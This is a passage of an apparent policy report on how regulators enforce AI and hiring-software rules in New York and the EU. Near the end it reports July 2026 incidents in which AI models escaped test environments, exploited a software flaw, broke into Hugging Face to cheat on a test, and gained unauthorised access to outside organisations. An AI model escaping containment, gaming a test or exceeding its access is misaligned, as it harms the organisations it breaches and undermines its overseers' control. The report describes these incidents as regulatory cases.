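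The published audits were also less informative than they looked. Gerchick and colleagues found missing demographic data, unclear pooling of results from different sources and questionable uses of test data. Once they allowed for applicants of unknown race or sex, many of the tools could have fallen below the four-fifths threshold, as in the example of the 40 applicants above. A ratio above the threshold may therefore depend on which applicants chose to report their race or sex. This does not prove that the tools were biased, because nobody knows the race or sex of the applicants who did not report it.

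### The department's reply and its new leadership

In its reply to the comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is unconvincing because the complaint line and the reviews that should have supplied the evidence had failed. The shortage of resources is a better argument, but it does not explain why staff ignored a workbook they already had.

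The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, training for staff in different divisions, and records that track each complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in investigations. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

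A new mayor took office in January 2026, and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn's review of the first three months, describes action on hidden fees, subscriptions, couriers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, but none under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk.

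There are signs that this could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. The following month, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a department with more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and listed algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the extra staff and the new division would address the shortage the department had complained of. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reported in May that a City Council member had also proposed an AI oversight office within the department, where New Yorkers could complain about algorithms that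 affect hiring, housing or credit.

### What better inspectors could have fixed

Misrouting calls, leaving a workbook unused and not seeking advice are administrative failures. Some inspectors lacked technical skill, but the larger problem was that nobody made sure they used the help available. The department can correct all of this without a new law, and has mostly agreed to do so.

Even skilled reviewers would have had few audits to examine. The students found no audit for 373 of the 391 employers in their sample. Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether it covers them, and employers that decide they aren't covered don't have to explain why. Inspectors in New York therefore have no record of that reasoning to request. The EU AI Act is stricter on this point, since providers must document and register the exemptions they grant themselves.

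The City Council shares responsibility for this with the department, which wrote the three narrow tests for "substantially assist" and so made its own cases harder to prove. Industry lobbying also helped shape the definition of a covered tool, according to research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues summarise.

The department may also have chosen to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Local Law 144 does not require a complaint before enforcement, but it does not spell out any investigative powers either. WilmerHale writes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is describing the department's work under general consumer-protection law. If that power extends to Local Law 144, officials could ask employers which software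 they use and how recruiters weigh the scores. The students could not do that, so null compliance would be less of an obstacle for the department than it was for them.

The department has actively looked for violations of other rules. DCWP (2026) announced in February that it was inspecting employment agencies across the city and had sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them. Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, but the campaign was about illegal fees. A similar letter asking employers about their hiring software would cost little to send, though staff would have to check the answers.

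The law mainly requires disclosure, and more inspections would not change that. In *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, Levine (2026) argued for clear limits rather than disclosure as a remedy for large inequalities of power. One of his examples was the city's minimum pay for delivery workers, now more than $22 an hour. An inspector can compare a courier's pay with that figure without understanding the app's algorithm. A minimum impact ratio would give inspectors of hiring software a similar figure, but it would be easier to manipulate, because an employer could look for an auditor willing to choose data that produce a passing ratio.

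## How data-protection authorities choose and decide AI cases

Complaints take up much of the staff's time at Europe's data-protection authorities, whereas New York's department received too few to know what employers were doing. Anyone can complain under the GDPR, usually without paying. For each complaint, officials decide how thoroughly to investigate, what to ask the company for and which article of the regulation to rely on. If they find a violation, they also choose between a reprimand, an order, a ban and a fine.

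### More complaints than staff can investigate

*GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), is the fullest account of this work from the inside. It draws on 70 interviews with authority heads and staff in all 27 member states, carried out between June 2022 and June 2023. Most interviewees said that they had to answer every complaint but lacked the time and people to do it. Many complaints were minor, and disputes over a neighbour's security camera came up repeatedly. Staff at many authorities described backlogs, and those at two admitted that they could not deal with every complaint as the GDPR requires.

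Investigations that an authority starts on its own initiative suffer most, although they can uncover uses of AI that the public has not noticed. One staff member told FRA, "People can't complain about that because they don't know at all."

Officials cope in ways Lipsky would have recognised, by grouping similar complaints, sending standard replies and encouraging settlements. About half the national authorities had never settled a complaint amicably, while those in Ireland, Luxembourg, Hungary and Austria had each settled several hundred. The same grievance may therefore end in a negotiation in one country and a formal decision in another. Better organisation also helps. Denmark's authority mapped its procedures to find wasted effort, and its processing times fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022.

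Under the GDPR, authorities must handle every complaint but need to investigate only "to the extent appropriate". The Austrian privacy group noyb (2022) argued that this does not allow them to "pick and choose" which complaints to investigate. In September 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held in a German case that an authority that finds a violation does not always have to impose a fine or another corrective measure. In January 2025, it held that the Austrian authority could not refuse a person's complaint merely because that person had filed many. Officials therefore have much more freedom in deciding what to do about a complaint than in deciding whether to accept it.

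Authorities can also delay deciding a complaint. Noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* says that three years for a decision on an illegal cookie banner "is no exception" in Austria, where the legal deadline is six months. Noyb files many such complaints and is not a neutral source, but FRA's interviewees also described long delays.

### What officials can find out

Staff in almost ten countries told FRA that they had too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. At eight or more authorities, specialists tended to leave for better-paid private jobs once the authority had trained them. Several interviewees thought that authorities were "mostly unprepared" to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI. When organisations asked about new technology, one authority almost always referred them to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where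 the national authorities coordinate their work.

The lack of expertise limits what officials can ask for. Officials who can't examine a system themselves depend on documents the company supplies, and interviewees complained that these arrived late or were poor. One staff member said colleagues would not know how to copy and unlock a server during a surprise inspection. Another authority, too short of staff to travel, asked notaries to inspect premises on its behalf, but often had to go anyway because the notary's visit had been useless.

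FRA did not check these statements, and officials have an interest in saying that they need more money. At two authorities, legal officers said that a lack of resources prevented some investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. The interviews also ended in mid-2023, when authorities had only begun to examine ChatGPT. Still, officials in many countries reported the same shortages, so their complaints probably reflect more than a wish for larger budgets.

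Officials who are short of engineers can still choose a legal ground that doesn't require testing the software, such as whether a company properly explained an automated refusal. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), the Board's annual report for 2025, describes a Hamburg case in which a finance company's software had rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit ratings. The company did not properly explain the rejections when the applicants asked for reasons, and the Hamburg authority fined it €492,000 for violating their rights in automated decisions.

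Ireland's data-protection authority spent nearly four years on the Department of Social Protection's use of facial matching. It ended the case in June 2025 with a reprimand, fines of €550,000 and an order to stop processing the biometric data within nine months unless the department could identify a valid lawful basis. Whether such a basis exists is a legal question, which an authority can answer without measuring how often the software mismatches faces. Deciding a case on this ground is reasonable, but it may leave errors and bias unexamined.

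### How often cases end in a fine

Few cases end in a fine. Using the Board's statistics, noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) puts the average at 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and authorities' own investigations. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84 percent, and the Netherlands the lowest, 0.03 percent. The rate was 0.10 percent in France and 0.26 percent in Ireland.

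More recent figures give the number of fines but not the share of cases that led to one. The EDPB lists 2,161 fines in 2025, worth about €1.15 billion. Slovakia imposed 542 of them, averaging less than €900. Ireland imposed four, but one was a €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring personal data to China. Together, Ireland and France accounted for almost 88 percent of the total value.

A low rate can therefore mean that an authority does little, concentrates on a few expensive cases, or prefers milder measures. The law firm CMS suggests that Sweden's authority, for instance, tends to advise, warn or reprimand before it fines.

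Noyb compares Spain's 378 data-protection fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is unfair for complicated cases, which take far more judgement than a speeding ticket, but fairer for cookie banners and unanswered requests for data, which officials could largely process by routine.

### Clearview AI in six countries

Under the EU's one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads any cross-border case, and the others can object to its draft decision. The one-stop shop does not apply to a company with no establishment in the EU, so each national authority can act against such a company separately.

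Clearview AI is an American company with no EU establishment. It copies pictures of faces from the public internet, turns them into numerical templates and sells searches of the resulting database, mainly to police forces. Six authorities examined essentially the same conduct and reached different decisions.

| Authority | Year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 2021 | Delete the template of the one man who complained; no fine |
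| Italy | 2022 | €20 million fine; stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million fine; stop collecting and delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million fine; stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece |
| France | 2021–2023 | Formal notice, then a €20 million fine and a deletion order, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million fine; orders backed by up to €5.1 million in further penalties |

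The authorities agreed that Clearview had no lawful basis for building templates of people's faces, but they disagreed about how much of the problem they should address. Hamburg's officials treated the matter as one man's complaint and ordered a remedy for him, although the database presumably included many other people from the city. The French authority gave Clearview two months to comply before fining it. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million, the GDPR's ceiling for serious violations unless 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover is higher. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), provisionally announced a fine of about £17 million, then cut it by more than half.

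These differences have mattered less than they should, because no authority is known to have collected any of its fine. Clearview maintains that European data-protection law does not apply to it, and an authority cannot easily collect from a company with no assets in its country. France fined Clearview an extra €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was obeying the first decision. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

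Clearview challenged its UK fine in court. A first tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because the company served only law-enforcement and national-security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors (DLA Piper, 2025). 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the first tribunal accepted that the law could apply to a company based abroad, but held that it did not cover this kind of activity.

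The regulator appealed and largely won. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held in October 2025 that Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police and government agencies did not exempt it. The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law, but Clearview obtained permission to appeal before that decision was made.

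The Court of Appeal heard that appeal in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside UK law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues that only the states can claim such protection. Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Clearview has reason to exaggerate this risk, but the argument suggests that the deletion order worries it more than the fine does. More than four years after the ICO imposed the fine and the deletion order, the British courts were still deciding whether it had the power to impose them.

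### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

The order covered much more than the fault. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for training its models on them. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

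In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, including for training;
- base the training on consent or legitimate interest and not on its contract with users;
- let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and have false information corrected or erased;
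- ask users to confirm their age, and submit a plan for stronger age checks;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI made enough of these changes. An official could check most of them by opening the website. It was harder to determine whether the training had been lawful, and the Garante left that question for a full investigation.

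That investigation took until November 2024. In its decision, announced in December, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and had not properly informed users. It also faulted the company for failing to report the March 2023 breach to it and for lacking age checks. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign across Italian media, as Lewis Silkin (2025) reports. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue for the period.

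The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* confirms. The annulment also cancelled the media campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI's lawyers.

The court overturned the Garante's decision because the Garante was not entitled to decide the case. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, the GDPR's one-stop shop. The judge did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the GDPR. The court published its full reasoning only in May, and early reports were misleading. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling, the day after it was issued, as overturning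 the substance of the decision.

OpenAI had set up an establishment in Ireland in February 2024, during the Italian investigation. It had ordinary commercial reasons to open an office in Dublin, as many American technology companies have. The Garante passed any continuing violations to the Irish authority but decided the earlier ones itself. If a company's move can also end an authority's power over past conduct, a slow investigation gives the company time to choose its regulator. An authority investigating a company based outside the EU therefore now has a strong reason to finish quickly.

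PPC Land overlooks at least one related case when it calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

The emergency order achieved more than the fine. Within about four weeks, OpenAI had given people in Italy a clearer notice and a way to object. The fine came twenty months after the investigation began, and a court later overturned it. The order worked because OpenAI wanted Italian users. Clearview does not sell to the European public, so an authority has no comparable way to pressure it.

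### How the Board tries to align authorities

After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, other authorities considered doing the same. The Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce so that officials could compare their investigations and avoid a series of uncoordinated decisions. In 2025 it widened the taskforce to cover all generative AI. The group deals with companies that have no European establishment, where authorities are most likely to diverge, but it only exchanges information and cannot tell a national authority what to decide.

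The Board has a stronger power in one-stop-shop cases. If the lead authority rejects other authorities' objections to its draft decision, the Board can settle the dispute with a binding decision. It had adopted 11 binding decisions by late 2023, two of them under an urgency procedure, according to the EDPB (2023). The Irish authority sued the Board over decisions telling it to investigate Meta further, and lost in January 2025.

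The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, although national authorities issued 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop. The EDPB takes this as a sign of growing consensus. It may be right, but understaffed authorities may also be objecting less, because objecting to another authority's draft takes time and expertise. Staff at five or more authorities told FRA that cross-border cases were too complex and demanding for them.

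The Board's main attempt at a common interpretation of data-protection law for AI models is an opinion it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The authority asked when a model counts as anonymous, when a company may rely on legitimate interest to train or use one, and what happens if a model was trained unlawfully.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. It did not accept, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a trained model contains only numerical parameters and no personal data. The developer has to document that the model meets the Board's test, and the authority has to assess the evidence case by case.

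Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without asking for consent, provided it passes a test with three steps:

1. The company must have a lawful, clearly defined and real interest, such as developing a chatbot.
2. The processing must be necessary, so that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

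At the third step, officials consider, among other things, whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. A company can strengthen its case with safeguards, such as removing identifying details before training or offering an unconditional right to object.

If a model was trained unlawfully, the effects depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. A different company that adopts the model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, and how thoroughly it should check depends on the risks. If the developer has genuinely anonymised the model, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The authority can still penalise the training, and in serious cases it can order the developer to erase the model.

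Officials who apply the opinion ask the same questions but may reach different answers. Testing whether someone can extract personal data from a model takes the technical skill that authorities say they lack. The balancing test takes less technical skill, but two reasonable officials can apply it to the same facts and disagree.

### Meta's use of public posts

Meta provided the first big test of the opinion. In June 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the company had paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead from 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not ask for users' consent, but they could object through an online form.

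Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority led. On 21 May it announced that Meta had responded to its concerns with clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and measures to remove identifying details. It did not block the training, but it asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working and said it would keep monitoring the company.

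Hamburg's authority was more doubtful and opened an urgency procedure to stop Meta from training on German users' data. According to the EDPB, this procedure lets an authority other than the lead authority protect people on its own territory for up to three months.

Meanwhile a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective alternative, since it could not reliably anonymise so much data. In weighing users' interests, the judges considered it important that the posts were already public and that people could object or make them private. The ruling was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings.

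Four days later, as the training began, Hamburg dropped its procedure. It said a separate German measure was no longer the right instrument because the European authorities would evaluate Meta's practice together.

The Irish and Hamburg officials applied the same opinion to the same company. Ireland's authority had been negotiating with Meta for about a year and could point to concessions it had won. Hamburg's authority did not have that role and could only try to stop the training temporarily or let it proceed. These different roles probably explain at least part of the disagreement.

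Ireland's approach secured improvements for users, but Meta's report was not due until about five months after the training began, and it is difficult to remove the influence of particular posts from a trained model. The Irish authority also did not formally decide that the training was lawful. The closest thing to such a decision came from a court in another country, after a few days of urgent proceedings.

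### Is it sensible to choose?

Authorities often cite their limited resources to defend selective enforcement. They cannot investigate thousands of complaints with equal care, and one inquiry into a widely used AI system may protect more people than hundreds of rulings on neighbours' security cameras. Punishing a few companies can also influence others. In a noyb survey of data-protection professionals, 61.5 percent said that a fine against another organisation would affect compliance at their own.

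noyb replies that authorities lack the will and not the money. It notes that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62 percent in four years without a significant increase in fines. But budgets have to be set against workload, and one authority told FRA that its complaints had risen by 80 percent in two years. The number of fines is also a poor measure of will. The Dutch authority, which had the lowest rate of fines in Europe up to 2023, imposed the largest one on Clearview the following year.

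A better objection is that authorities rarely choose cases the way the defence assumes. The defence depends on officials picking the cases that pose the greatest risk, but most of FRA's interviewees said they had to put complaints first and start their own investigations with whatever time was left. Clearview shows another weakness, because several authorities spent scarce time on a company that was unlikely to pay any of them, and each repeated much of the others' work. One or two decisions would have settled the principle, and the other authorities could have looked at companies with offices and customers in Europe.

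Data-protection authorities can justify examining only some cases if they choose them deliberately and explain how. Denmark's authority publishes a yearly list of the kinds of processing it plans to examine, without naming organisations. It also uses its own records to find targets, and a staff member there told FRA that organisations it never hears from might be more interesting to inspect than those that report many data breaches.

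## Who enforces the EU AI Act and what they have done so far

The AI Act lets each EU country choose the public bodies that will enforce it, so some data-protection officials are also becoming AI inspectors. These national authorities check AI systems, while the European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies but had announced no formal proceedings against any of them.

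### How the Act divides the work

Market surveillance authorities have the broadest task: they enforce the Act's bans, its transparency duties and its rules for high-risk systems. The name comes from EU product law, under which inspectors check goods already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each country must appoint at least one such authority, and a country with several must pick one as the contact point for the public and other governments. These authorities are usually the first officials to look at a hiring tool, because its maker assesses its own product. Independent bodies must check certain biometric systems in advance, as well as products such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

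Data-protection authorities keep their GDPR powers whenever an AI system handles personal data. The Act also makes them, or a body with the same guarantees of independence, responsible for market surveillance of high-risk AI in policing, migration control and the courts. The two laws can overlap. Several authorities fined Clearview under the GDPR for building a facial-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet, a practice the AI Act has also banned since February 2025. In a similar case today, officials would have to decide which law to use, or whether to use both.

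Fundamental-rights bodies, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies, can request the documentation that companies must keep under the Act. If the documentation does not answer their questions, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test of the system. They cannot impose fines under the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries carry out the Act, found that all 27 EU countries had named such bodies by June 2026. Hungary and Latvia had each named one, while Belgium, Germany and Spain had each named 20.

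Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can also supervise an AI system, such as a chatbot, that a company builds on its own model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, checks AI used by EU institutions.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports researchers' concern that leaving so much enforcement to national authorities could lead to uneven results. The European AI Board can advise and coordinate but, unlike the European Data Protection Board, cannot issue binding decisions.

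### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose that in January 2028 a vendor launches the CV-scoring tool discussed earlier, and a rejected applicant complains that spring. The high-risk rules will already apply to the tool at launch, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the Act, unlike the GDPR, does not entitle the applicant to a decision. An official therefore has to judge whether one person's suspicion justifies opening a case, even though that person probably knows little about how the software works.

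If the official goes ahead, they next ask the vendor for its technical documentation and judge whether it describes the software that employers actually use. The official can also demand the data the vendor used to train and test the tool. They can ask for source code only in a reasoned request that explains why it is necessary for assessing compliance, and only after tests and checks of the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Deciding whether they have takes some technical knowledge, and the vendor's lawyers may dispute the decision.

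In this case, getting the code may not be worth a dispute. A trained model's treatment of applicants depends heavily on what it learned from the data, so an inspector could learn more by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex than by reading the code. EU product law lets inspectors obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely.

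The official then has to evaluate the risk. EU product law defines a risky product as one that could cause harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended use, and the AI Act applies this to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Suppose the tests show an impact ratio of 0.78 for women. An American official could compare that with the four-fifths rule of thumb, but the AI Act sets no threshold. If the authority finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must involve the bodies that protect them, and an equality body may take the same figure more seriously than an engineer at a telecoms regulator.

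If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the vendor to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within no more than 15 working days. That is little time to retrain a model, so the official may have to choose between accepting a quick adjustment that might not work and taking the tool away from employers in the middle of hiring. The authority can also order changes to a tool that complies with the rules but still endangers people's rights.

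If the problem extends to other countries, the authority informs their governments and the Commission. If the vendor does not act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the tool in its own country. The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the tool too. If another country objects, the Commission decides who is right. Officials in other countries therefore have to judge whether to challenge the decision, and an authority with too few staff to read the file will in effect accept another authority's interpretation of the Act.

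The vendor may also have to pay a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €35 million or 7 percent for a banned practice. The higher of the two figures is the maximum, except for small companies, where the lower one applies. Officials set the amount based on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company intended it and how far the company cooperated. Each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies.

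### Which duties apply now

Inspectors cannot yet run a case like this one, because the amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
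| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those providers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

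The delay gives authorities more time to hire and train inspectors, who should be able to start with finished guidelines and more than one technical standard.

Inspectors also have little to practise on, because vendors of hiring tools do not yet have to keep the files that inspectors will eventually read. Finance ministries have less reason to pay for inspectors who will have no high-risk cases until the end of 2027, and specialists hired early may leave before then, as specialists at data-protection authorities have done. However, the Commission has asked organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test its draft template for fundamental-rights assessments, so officials may see some trial versions.

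The delay also reduces the number of systems to inspect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities will eventually have to comply even without such a change. An inspector in 2028 will often first have to find out when the vendor launched a tool and whether later updates significantly changed its design.

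Until then, inspectors have some work enforcing the bans and the transparency duties. Providers must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, for example with a notice at the start of a chatbot conversation, unless this is "obvious". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Desara Dushi calls that word vague and open to interpretation. Inspectors could learn how to run the procedure from cases about missing notices, but not how to evaluate a model.

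### Which countries are ready

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. Marcelin reports that the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026.

That figure is a poor measure of readiness. The European Commission marked three of the eight countries as awaiting a final national decision, and it left the entries blank for some countries that had already passed a law. The Future of Life Institute used a stricter test, which was whether a country had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which appoints the independent bodies that check some systems in advance. On 17 June 2026, it counted nine countries that had designated both, 12 that had partly done so and six that had designated neither. Only five of the nine countries that met this test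 are among the Commission's eight.

Denmark has authorities to enforce the Act, although it is one of the countries whose entries are blank on the Commission's list. A law in force since 2 August 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government, the data-protection authority and the Court Administration market surveillance authorities, with the Agency in the leading role.

Finland's law for enforcing the AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the Act's rules on inspections began to apply. It divided enforcement among existing regulators, including the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency, and made Traficom, the transport and communications agency, the contact point. Their inspectors know how to handle product cases, though some may never have examined an AI model.

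Poland planned a new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The lower house of parliament passed the bill on 11 June 2026 and sent it to the upper house. A new body can recruit specialists from the start but has no established routines, and the commission's name suggests that it has two goals, development and safety, which could conflict. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. The Act requires these authorities to be impartial, and the minister's role in promoting business could conflict with that.

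A company that sells AI systems across Europe will therefore deal with different kinds of officials. Cyprus has one authority for everything, while Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Latvia plans to use its consumer-protection centre as the contact point. If Lipsky was right that overloaded officials fall back on familiar routines, a cybersecurity agency and a consumer-protection centre may look for different faults in the same product.

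### Finding the staff

Staffing an authority is harder than naming one. Article 70 of the Act requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and computing. They must also understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Few people know all of this, so each authority needs a team, but the Act does not say how large it should be. Several data-protection authorities already have too few IT experts.

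The AI Office has more specialists, though not many for its task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that its evaluation unit had 36 people. Two days later, Soares cited a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

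These figures differ slightly, but roughly 70 people work on safety and compliance, and they deal with some of the richest companies in the world. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models.

### The first enforcement steps

There is little public record of national enforcement. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, governments shared their experience with market surveillance and the banned practices, but Uuk's account mentions no specific company or case. Some authorities may have opened investigations without announcing them. National authorities must report to the Commission every year, and their reports should eventually be more informative than press coverage or the lists of supposed fines on compliance websites.

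The Commission's work began with two widely reported incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Later that month, Anthropic said that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

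The Commission's power to investigate model providers took effect on 2 August, and the Commission first used it later that month. Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked makers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

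The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It approached companies that had ignored informal questions or had not published the required summary of their training data, an omission officials can spot without testing a model.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which quotes the news agency AFP.

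In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November, the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

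Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, sets the procedure it must follow if it opens proceedings. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and, on request, access to the file. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision, though it can reopen the case later, for example if the company misled it. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk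 of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

The hardest question for the Commission may be whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Several lawyers think this means the Act doesn't apply to them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly.

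That argument would be stronger if the models were already on sale, because the exemption for testing ends when a model reaches the market. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to attack anyone. The companies could also object that both incidents took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them, although their duties already applied.

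### Dialogue first or penalties first

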